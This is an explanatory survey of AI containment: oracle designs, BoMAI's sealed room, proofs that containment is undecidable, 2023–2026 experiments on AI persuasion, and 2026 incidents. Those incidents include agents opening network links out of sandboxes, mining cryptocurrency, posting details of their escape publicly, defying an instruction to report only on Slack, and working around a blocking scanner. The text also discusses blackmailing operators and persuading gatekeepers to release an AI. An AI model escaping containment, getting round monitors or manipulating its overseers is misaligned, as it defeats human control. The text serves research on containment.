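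One participant answered that the boxed AI could supply the proof, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. People would still need a formal language for defining friendliness, and the participant conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem. Another participant suggested having the AI write a textbook on how to build a friendly AI, so that researchers could learn the theory and build one themselves. That would restore the wide channel that the box had removed, since a textbook of 100,000 words carries at least 600,000 bits by the estimate used for the chat.

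Encrypted computation is also extremely slow. *FHE can't save us* (2024) estimates that it takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as long as ordinary computing. On the same machines, a training run that normally takes a month would take 83 years at the lower figure and 83,000 years at the higher one. The essay argues that even after several hardware breakthroughs, encrypted computation might still take 10 to 100 times as long, which no company facing competition would accept voluntarily.

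The essay raises another problem, which is that even if the computation became practical, whoever held the decryption key would control a superintelligence. Several countries could each hold part of the key and share the computation so that none saw all of it, but by the essay's estimate this would multiply the computation required by at least another hundred. One reader replied that shared computation could replace homomorphic encryption instead of adding to it, and would then be several orders of magnitude faster. If that is right, the strongest objection to an encrypted box is the lack of a good test for its output.

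A filter also can't make an AI cooperate. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), a follow-up to Christiano's post, imagines a brilliant genie that hates its owner and can speak only through a filter the owner controls. If the genie expects an answer to help its owner, it can refuse to give one. A design meant to produce useful answers must therefore give the AI a reason to provide them.

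### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a design whose rewards give the oracle nothing to gain from manipulating its readers. The paper assumes a worst case in which at least one of the oracle's possible outputs will lead people to release it, and escape brings the highest reward available. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle will always choose such an output.

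A *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose health officials ask how many people will be in hospital on 1 March, and the oracle writes down a number. On most runs, the system shuts the oracle down with no reward and then shows the officials the number. On a small, randomly chosen fraction of runs, perhaps one in a hundred, it hides the number from everyone, which is called an "erasure". After an erasure, an automatic system waits until 1 March, looks up the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was.

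The reward formula is

*R* = *I*(*E*) × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *E* is the erasure, *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer. *I*(*E*) is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is a "proper scoring rule", a way of scoring forecasts under which the best strategy is to report the value one actually expects. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign. If the true figure is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 scores −25 on average, while an answer of 10 scores −50.

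Since *I*(*E*) is zero when people read the answer, nothing they do afterwards can raise the reward. The oracle's best answer is its expected value of *F* given that an erasure happens, however rare erasures are. The oracle also gets no reward for escaping, because it has already shut down by the time it could persuade anybody to help it.

The answer therefore describes what would happen if nobody saw it, which is often what people want from a warning. If the oracle forecasts 9,000 patients and officials respond with a vaccination campaign, the real number may be only 3,000. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) calls such a forecast a self-negating prophecy. An oracle rewarded for being right about the real outcome would instead have an incentive to phrase its forecast so that people's reactions made it come true.

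Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the difference in a small experiment. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. When people saw it, the profit was 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, a public forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. The network learned only from the erased runs. Its error fell to zero on those runs but not on the public ones, where its predictions changed the outcome. A network trained on the public runs could have removed that error by predicting 10.5 for that company, a forecast that would have been accurate only because people believed it (70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5).

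*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using diagrams of cause and effect. In an ordinary question-answering system, the answer affects the state of the world, which in turn affects the reward. In the counterfactual oracle, the actual state of the world does not affect the reward, so the system has no incentive to influence it.

The method depends on the automatic scoring system. An oracle that could deceive or tamper with this system could gain a reward for a false answer. The system must also be able to measure the outcome, which restricts the questions. A question about whether a new treatment works is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the forecast. They must also not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then base its answer on what people would do after reading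 the second one's.

Erasures can also do harm. When an answer is erased, officials receive no warning, and an epidemic may go unchecked. Making erasures rarer reduces this harm but slows learning. If one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 1,000 scored examples takes about 100,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so the operators do not have to hide real answers.

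Armstrong and O'Rourke let a counterfactual oracle give answers of any length because it has no reason to misuse them. This argument holds for an AI that cares only about the specified reward. An AI that had learned another goal in training could still use a long answer to persuade people, and the reward formula would not prevent this.

### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* chooses its answer from a list written by its operators, who include only outputs they believe are safe. An answer that would persuade them to release the oracle is not on the list. To allow more general answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

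People read every answer, so the oracle's reward can depend on how they react. For example, the operators might list the companies on a stock exchange and ask which share will perform best over the coming week. The reward is (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of companies and *r* is the chosen company's final rank, so the oracle earns 1 for naming the best performer and 0 for naming the worst. But a public answer may lead investors to buy the share, so the oracle might do best by naming a company that its answer would push to the top. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

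The oracle can also help with decisions that are hard to score, such as which research project to fund. The operators fund the project it recommends and another they pick at random from the same list. They later compare the two, using their own judgement if they like, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This is a practical way to get advice on open-ended work from an answer of a few bits, but the operators have to pay for a second project each time.

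The reward must cover only one answer at a time. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could send a dangerous message in harmless pieces. Several oracles could do the same together. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but the combinations form a list of 1,024 that nobody has checked. If the operators can score only the complete answer, both oracles gain by producing halves that form a dangerous message. The problem disappears if the operators can verify and reward the first half before running the second oracle.

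Nobody knows how long the shortest dangerous message is, and the false "yes" to the reactor engineers is only one bit long. The list is safe only if people have thought through what they will do after each answer, including a wrong one. The two designs would also work together. A counterfactual oracle with a short list of answers would have no reason to manipulate its readers and little room to do so, but it could answer fewer questions than either design alone.

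### Sealing the operator in with the AI

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, allowed a real conversation but placed the person inside the box. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints short texts on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI is designed to maximise only the rewards of the current session, or episode.

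The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button. This ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent receives zero reward for every remaining step. By the time anything it said can affect the outside world, the agent has already received all the rewards it is trying to maximize. Money, power or a copy of itself on another computer could not increase those rewards, so it would gain nothing by persuading the operator to help it from outside.

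The proposed room is as elaborate as Drexler's sealed laboratory. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams that pass through the glass. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, killing the operator. Cohen and colleagues thought the job would still be much safer than a coal miner's. They also considered whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, and found that a typical person stops only one every few years.

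The agent must also believe that outside events can't affect its reward, and the walls don't guarantee that it will. It learns how the world works from experience, and that experience may fit two theories equally well. Its reward could be the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. An agent that believed the second theory might trick the operator into doing something after leaving that would alter the memory. Its past experience would not have disproved this theory, since nobody had tampered with the memory before.

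Cohen and colleagues therefore made BoMAI favor theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a theory's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra units cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. A theory that models events both inside and outside the room should need more memory than one that models only the room. If the penalty is severe enough, the agent will probably come to reject theories in which outside events affect its reward.

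They proved that this eventually happens, with a probability that approaches certainty as the penalty increases. The proof assumes that sufficiently accurate theories of the dangerous kind always need more memory. As preliminary evidence, they found that successful game-playing programs generally had larger neural networks when their environments were larger. The smallest good networks were 8 to 24 units wide for tasks with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units wide for two tasks with 24 variables. This supports a general connection between a system's size and the memory needed to model it, but it is far from a test of theories about a sealed room.

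To learn, BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions. It does so more often when it expects to learn a lot, and less often over time. Cohen and colleagues proved that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof requires the agent's candidate theories to include the true description of the world, which makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice. Cohen and colleagues offered BoMAI as a precise model that might guide practical designs. They could give only informal reasons for expecting the agent to be safe before it had learned enough.

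BoMAI could still deceive the operator inside the room. It earns reward for a convincing answer, and a correct answer earns more only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues thought people could solve this problem by trial and error, since an agent with no outside ambitions would not use its mistakes to gain power. For example, the operators could ask for a proposal in one session and for the best argument against it in the next. That works if they discover a faulty proposal before it does much damage, but the engineers who installed the power-station controls in the earlier example might not discover the fault in time.

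Blackmail was a greater concern. The agent could threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. It could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room. This works well against an open threat, but less well if the operator has already learned something harmful and passes it on without realising. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, keeps the human operator because nobody knows how to write an automatic reward for tasks such as producing good arguments or a promising research agenda, which are also the tasks on which a person is easiest to mislead.

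### Safe answers and useful answers

All these designs give up some usefulness for safety. A yes-or-no answer gives no explanation, a safe question only saves time, and an encrypted box needs a test that a computer can run. Babcock and colleagues left open how much an AI could safely communicate. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) observe in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that the most secure method could make the AI useless.

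A theorem with a machine-checked proof used to be the standard example of a safe but not very helpful output. People write a mathematical statement in a formal language, the AI supplies a proof, and a simple program checks whether every step is valid. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. Many people assumed that such proofs would do little for the world's larger problems.

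Mathematics now provides a better test of that assumption. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November 2026, and that it passed the proof checker Lean. The conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-sided shape, even in a very high dimension. Huiberts counts it as one of the two big open problems in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints. The disproof shows that a checked proof can settle a question that specialists care about a great deal.

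A boxed AI could have delivered that result through an extremely narrow channel. Mathematicians would write the conjecture and its negation in Lean before running the AI. The AI would submit a proof of either one, and the operators would see only which statement the checker had accepted. That takes one bit, or slightly more if the AI may also fail to find a proof. Unlike with the answer to the reactor engineers, the AI couldn't use this bit to deceive anyone unless the checker had a flaw or the mathematicians had written down the wrong statement.

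Besides that bit, mathematicians would want to see the counterexample and understand why it works, but a long proof can contain a great deal of other information. An AI can usually prove the same statement in many ways, and its choice of names, order and method could carry a message. Another program could remove much of this freedom by rewriting the proof in a standard form. Readers would have to weigh the remaining risk against what they hoped to learn.

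Engineers also use proofs outside pure mathematics. In safety-critical work such as train scheduling, they use formal verification to prove that a program meets a precise specification. An AI could supply a program with such a proof, and the checker would reject any program that failed to meet the specification. It would still accept a program with harmful behaviour that the specification does not forbid. The channel is therefore useful where people can state exactly what they want, but too restrictive for most questions about medicine or public policy.

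A proof guarantees that a statement is true, but the statement can still be dangerous. If an AI proved that a certain fast method could factor very large numbers, anyone who read the method could break much of today's encryption. The statements people ask an AI to prove therefore need the same kind of review as Yampolskiy's safe questions.

### Whether an algorithm could decide

Most of these restrictions would be unnecessary if a checker could examine any AI and determine whether it would cause harm. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no such checker can exist. Their argument, first posted in 2016, builds on a result Alan Turing proved in 1936.

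The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, running on a given input, will stop or run forever. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. If one existed, a program could use it to predict its own behavior and then do the opposite.

Alfonseca and colleagues reduce this problem to the problem of detecting harm. Suppose there is an algorithm, *Harm*, that takes any program and input and always determines correctly whether running them will harm people. Now take any program *T* and input *I*, and build a new program in two steps:

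1. Run *T* on *I*, with no connection to the outside world.
2. If *T* stops, carry out an action that is known to harm people.

The new program harms people if and only if *T* stops, so applying *Harm* to it would show whether *T* stops, for every *T* and *I*. *Harm* would therefore solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do this, so *Harm* cannot exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" (2021) applies the undecidability of the halting problem to superintelligence. It assumes that such a machine could run any program and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. It concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, which it defines as blocking the machine when it would do harm and allowing it to run otherwise.

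The proof is sound, but it rules out only a method that works for *every* program. It may still be possible to determine whether a particular program is safe, just as a program that prints "hello" and stops will obviously halt despite Turing's theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this in their definition of the halting problem. They also accept that approximate methods can make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

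One of their own illustrations has since become evidence for the objection. A "busy beaver" is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every size. The best known machine with five states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and in 2021 nobody knew whether another could beat it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a machine-checked proof that none could. People solved this case even though the general problem is undecidable.

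Designers of a box also have an easier task than the theorem describes, because they may refuse to run harmless programs. They could run only those that come with a proof of safety that passes a checker. This rule would reject many harmless programs, but the theorem doesn't forbid it. They could also stop every program after a fixed number of steps, so they wouldn't need to know whether it would have run forever.

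Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would not suit a superintelligence, because helping with epidemics or climate change would require a general-purpose programming language and detailed information about the state of the world. They add that existing verification methods work only on much more limited programs. This is a strong point about usefulness, but it depends on current methods and needs and doesn't follow from the halting problem. If an oracle is permitted only two answers, people can consider the consequences of each without predicting which one it will choose, however complicated its program is.

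They also point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war. People use their phones anyway, because experience gives them good reason to think it won't. They admit that computability theory can't settle whether similar confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

Lampson doubted that anyone could list every channel in a real machine, and that doubt applies to each particular box, whatever an algorithm can decide in general. Another practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to state in a programming language exactly what counts as harming people, although the undecidability proof assumes that someone can. For a particular AI, this is a greater obstacle than the halting problem, because no checker can test for a condition that nobody has written down.

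## How well AI systems persuade people (2023–2026)

If no dependable check can catch harmful answers, the safety of a box that permits open-ended answers depends on how people react to them. Bostrom and others had assumed that a more capable AI would be more persuasive, but they had little evidence beyond analogies and a few role-play games. Once language models could hold a fluent conversation, researchers could measure how well they persuade people.

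Most of the experiments follow the same plan. A participant rates their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talks with an AI or a human persuader, and then rates it again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The persuader's effect is the difference in points between the two groups' final ratings.

On average, early studies found AI and people about equally persuasive. A 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies and found no significant difference between the two, according to Linch (2026) in the Forethought article *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that the seven results varied widely. Most of the variation came from differences in the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The average is therefore weak evidence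 of how persuasive a recent model can be in conversation.

### What makes an AI persuasive

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities tested how well AI models persuade people in three experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that more than 76,000 people each talked with one of 19 models, in conversations that covered 707 political positions. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that a back-and-forth conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single fixed message, depending on the model.

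Of the strategies the researchers tried, telling a model to emphasise facts and evidence worked best. It made the model 27 per cent more persuasive than one told only to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values helped less. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, perhaps because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of reliable ones.

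Babcock and his colleagues had hoped that withholding information about the staff would make them harder to manipulate. Because tailoring arguments to a person has only a small effect, withholding that information may not help much against an AI that argues from general facts. It could still help against bribes and threats, which depend on knowing what a particular person wants or fears.

Extra training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. After further training on examples of successful persuasion, a small, freely available model persuaded people as well as or better than much larger ones. Developers who choose a level of containment based on a model's size could therefore underestimate how persuasive it is.

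People are also open to persuasion about choices they take seriously. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Tadepalli reports that the conversations changed preferences several times as much as a typical political advertisement does. Such advertisements change preferences very little, so this is less dramatic than it sounds. According to Simon, facts and evidence again accounted for most of the effect.

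### Four experiments against prepared opponents

The studies above did not show whether AI could beat skilled persuaders who have a reason to try hard. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results. Several of them work at AISI, which also funded the research.

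The first three experiments covered ten positions on UK policy. Each participant talked by text with an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which, typically for six exchanges over 14 minutes. The AI was one of six models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok that newer models have since replaced. It was instructed to persuade by providing information.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to champion debaters. The researchers found talented amateurs by holding a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and inviting roughly the best tenth. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions, and the researchers paid them to study the subjects beforehand. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations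 in their careers. The most persuasive person in each group won £1,000, except among the ordinary members of the public.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
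| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion-level debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, 8 hours of research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, 16 hours of research and 7 of practice in all | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any human group did. Even the smallest of these leads is unlikely to be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 persuaders in the first two experiments, and the best moved opinions by 9.9 points, four points less than the AI.

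Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent in the human groups. This measure is closer to a gatekeeper's problem than the average shift is, because it counts people who changed sides.

For the coaching, the debaters used a tool that let them talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

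### An AI held to human speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added a restricted AI that had to write at the debaters' length and pace. The unrestricted AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters, but the estimated difference between the restricted AI and those debaters was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

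They attribute this to the number of checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. A correlation across 13 averages can't prove that the claims caused the effect, but the *Science* experiments, in which researchers assigned the fact-heavy instructions at random, also suggest that they did.

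This is good evidence that limiting an AI's output weakens its persuasion, but also evidence that a moderate limit does not weaken it very much. The restriction cut the length of the AI's messages by about four-fifths but reduced their persuasive effect by less than a third, from nearly 14 points to a little under 10. A gatekeeper talking with the restricted AI would still face a persuader as good as a coached champion.

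The restricted AI could also send far more information than an oracle limited to a short list of answers. It sent about 350 words per conversation, or roughly 2,100 to 3,200 bits, more than a hundred times as much as twenty yes-or-no answers. The experiment supports keeping messages short in a box that allows conversation, but it doesn't measure how persuasive an AI could be with only a few bits.

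The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of length from that of speed, because the researchers restricted both at once. If the number of claims is what matters, shorter messages should help more than slower ones. Delay also gives a reader time to check what the AI has written, but the participants had little time for that because a conversation ended automatically if either person was inactive for four minutes.

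Checking claims would have been worthwhile, because participants were very poor at noticing false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no connection with whether participants thought the persuader had lied, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A gatekeeper who relies on instinct to detect dishonesty would probably do no better. One who waits for a colleague to check each factual claim before replying might do better, but nobody in these experiments had that option.

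### From opinions to actions

A gatekeeper has to act to release an AI, and people often change their opinions without changing what they do. The fourth experiment therefore measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

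Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with an unrelated conversation, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, a little over three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead is clear. Linch objects that people may decide very differently when more than a fraction of a pound is at stake. That is a serious limitation for gatekeeping, where someone might lose a job or cause a disaster.

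AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's research, covering dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one of these studies, which had 14,779 participants, a ten-minute conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition on the issue discussed from about 21 per cent to about 40 per cent. Signing a petition takes only a little more effort than moving a slider to report an opinion.

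The approaches that changed opinions most were not always the ones that changed behaviour most. Hackenburg and colleagues also note earlier work in which fact-heavy conversations changed opinions most but were less effective at getting people to act. An AI's score on opinion tests is therefore an unreliable guide to how often it could get someone to open a box. Such tests could overestimate or underestimate this ability, since a different approach might work better on behaviour.

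When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading is reassuring for elections, but a gatekeeper who was persuaded only briefly could still let an AI out.

### Little sign of it outside the laboratory

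After the American midterm elections of November 2026, Tadepalli found almost no sign that political campaigns and propagandists were getting results from AI, though they should be if it can out-persuade champions. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that spending, but they lost heavily and did worse than the polls had predicted in key races.

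This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many things affect an election and an advertisement is not a conversation. A campaign that used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters is a better comparison. Only 1.7 per cent of the people it contacted replied, and between a tenth and a fifth of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand people contacted. Tadepalli also points to the five foreign influence operations that OpenAI described in its first report on the subject. None of them gained a real audience, though they used models much older than those in the recent experiments.

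Tadepalli's explanation is that participants in an experiment volunteer their attention, trust the AI by default and may not hold their opinions very strongly, while people outside experiments ignore the message or close the window. Simon, who studies AI's social effects at Oxford, agrees that getting people to listen is harder than persuading them once they do. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That saving is useful for a campaign but smaller than one would expect if AI were irresistibly persuasive.

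Linch defines persuasion more broadly, to include deception, building relationships and influencing whole groups, and places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. Linch gives real-world results more weight than laboratory ones, and suspects that experiments understate what the models can do, partly because ethical rules limit the methods they may use. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98 per cent of human users, and some posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. OpenAI's own test of the same model, GPT-4o, had put its arguments at only about the 78th percentile, though it used paid raters instead of real forum users.

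People who doubt that current AI systems are especially persuasive can still worry about future ones. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders at politics, diplomacy or building a movement. An AI clearly better than the most gifted politician would be cause for concern, even if its arguments did not work like magic. Nobody has measured an AI at that level, so this part of the argument remains a forecast.

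### Why a gatekeeper is different

A facility pays its gatekeepers to read what the AI writes, perhaps for hours every day. That makes them much more like the experiments' participants than like voters in an election campaign, whose attention is hard to get. So the strongest reason for doubting that the experiments matter outside the laboratory doesn't apply to gatekeepers. They may also talk with the same AI hundreds of times, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or merely renew it as it fades.

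Other differences favour the gatekeeper. The participants had no training, no warning that anyone would try to manipulate them, and nobody to answer to. No rule forbade them to change their minds. Most of them probably had no strong reason to keep their first opinion about a policy, whereas a gatekeeper's job is to refuse.

Some of these protections may be weaker than they seem. Gatekeepers would know they were talking with an AI, but experiments have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Knowledge of the subject helps a little. In the first two experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. Nobody tested training or accountability, the protections a facility would rely on most.

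It is also hard to estimate the chance of release from a shift in average opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that gatekeepers' willingness to release an AI follows a bell curve on a scale of 0 to 100, with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and that they release it only above 70. About one in 32,000 would then release it without any persuasion. If the AI moves everyone up by 13 points, that becomes about one in 290. But if gatekeepers release it only above 90, the same persuasion leaves the chance at less than one in 700,000. A 13-point effect could therefore pose a serious danger or a negligible one, depending on how far people start from the point at which they would act, which the opinion studies do not measure.

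In *Persuasion Undermining Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) describe ways an AI's communication could weaken people's control over it, including its containment. They asked a small group of researchers to estimate the risks. The researchers gave widely varying answers about which scenarios were most dangerous, partly because they disagreed about how effective AI persuasion is.

### Professionals who followed a coin toss

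The closest evidence about people doing skilled work concerns advice rather than decisions to release an AI. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with Claude Code, an AI agent. The specialists had to advise a fictional farming co-operative on whether to expand or end a paid advisory programme. They made four decisions about the analysis, each with two defensible answers. One was whether to give every farm equal weight or count larger farms more.

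For each question, a coin toss decided which answer the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists didn't know this. If the agent had no influence, they would have agreed with it about half the time, but they agreed 86 per cent of the time. When they had already chosen the other answer, they switched in 60 per cent of cases, according to Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*.

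The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was less certain. Its preference raised the chance of a matching recommendation by 17 percentage points, but this difference could be due to chance. Predictions based on the coin tosses were correct for 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory result needs repeating, but it suggests that an AI could affect a large decision through the small technical choices that lead up to it, which a committee reviewing only the final recommendation would not see.

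Afterwards, 77 per cent of the specialists justified their choices with the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Interviewing them would therefore have revealed little about its influence. More than half felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

This is good evidence that an AI could steer people's decisions without leaving its box, but much weaker evidence that it could persuade them to release it. Both answers were defensible, so the specialists broke no rule and lost nothing by agreeing. They may have gone along with the agent to save effort on choices they thought unimportant. As Wright points out, they also knew nothing about running a farm, and experienced farmers might have resisted more.

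### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how often a current AI could persuade a trained person to release something important that was in their charge and that they were forbidden to release. In 2026 a model tried to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but one incident doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

Such an experiment would need staff screened and trained as they would be at a real facility, who would lose something substantial, such as a large bonus, if they broke the rule. They would also have to believe the situation was real. The sceptical forum post *levels of superpersuasion* objects that the players in the role-play games knew they were exchanging messages with Yudkowsky, not guarding a superintelligence. Researchers could reduce that problem by placing test requests among the ordinary ones that staff receive from AI systems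 at work, much as companies send their own employees fake phishing emails.

The comparison groups would matter as much as the AI. Some gatekeepers should face a skilled human persuader, to show whether an AI is any more dangerous. Others should face an AI limited to short messages or a fixed list of answers, or should need a colleague's agreement before they can act, to show which of these defences make persuasion less likely to succeed.

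The experiment would also have to be large. If no gatekeeper releases the AI in *n* independent sessions, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true release rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need 300 sessions without a release to rule out a rate of one in a hundred, and 30,000 to rule out one in ten thousand. Hackenburg and colleagues ran nearly 19,000 conversations with people recruited online, but trained staff are harder to find and more expensive. Their 43 coached debaters held 1,081 conversations. If trained gatekeepers completed that many sessions without a release, researchers could conclude only that the rate was probably below about one in 360. If the same few people took part repeatedly, researchers would learn even less about how others would respond.

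## How containment failed in AI tests in 2026

AI companies learned a good deal about containment by accident in 2026, when several of their models gained access to computers or people that the developers had meant to keep out of reach. Most of these models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with commands and software tools while nobody monitored them in real time.

### Three early escapes

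In March, news outlets reported that ROME, an agent being developed by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, had opened a connection to an outside computer during training and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either. The researchers found out because a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their servers, which they first took for an ordinary security problem. The channel was a network link that the sandbox should have restricted.

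In Anthropic's case, which became public in April, the company put an early version of its Claude Mythos model in a sandbox and told it to try to get out. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* reports that the model reached outside systems and emailed the researcher in charge. It then went beyond its instructions by posting details of what it had done on several public but hard-to-find websites. Since Yampolskiy's definition depends on what the authority has permitted, these posts are the clearest escape. The channel was again a network link. The model was already out when it sent the email, so the email did not help it escape.

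The third case involved conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model built to work unattended for very long periods. The model had found a better way to train a small language model, the subject of a public competition. OpenAI had told it to report results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the competition's rules called for entrants to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the competition's rules and spent about an hour finding a way past the limits of its sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up when they reached those limits.

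OpenAI quickly closed the posting but could not undo the leak, because other entrants had already seen it. The leak was harmless, and several later record-breaking entries built on the posting, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

On another task, a scanner blocked the same model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. The model worked around the scanner and told its user that it had. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a monitor that judged one action at a time was not enough. OpenAI suspended internal use of the model until it had a monitor that followed the whole sequence of actions.

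### The break-in at Hugging Face

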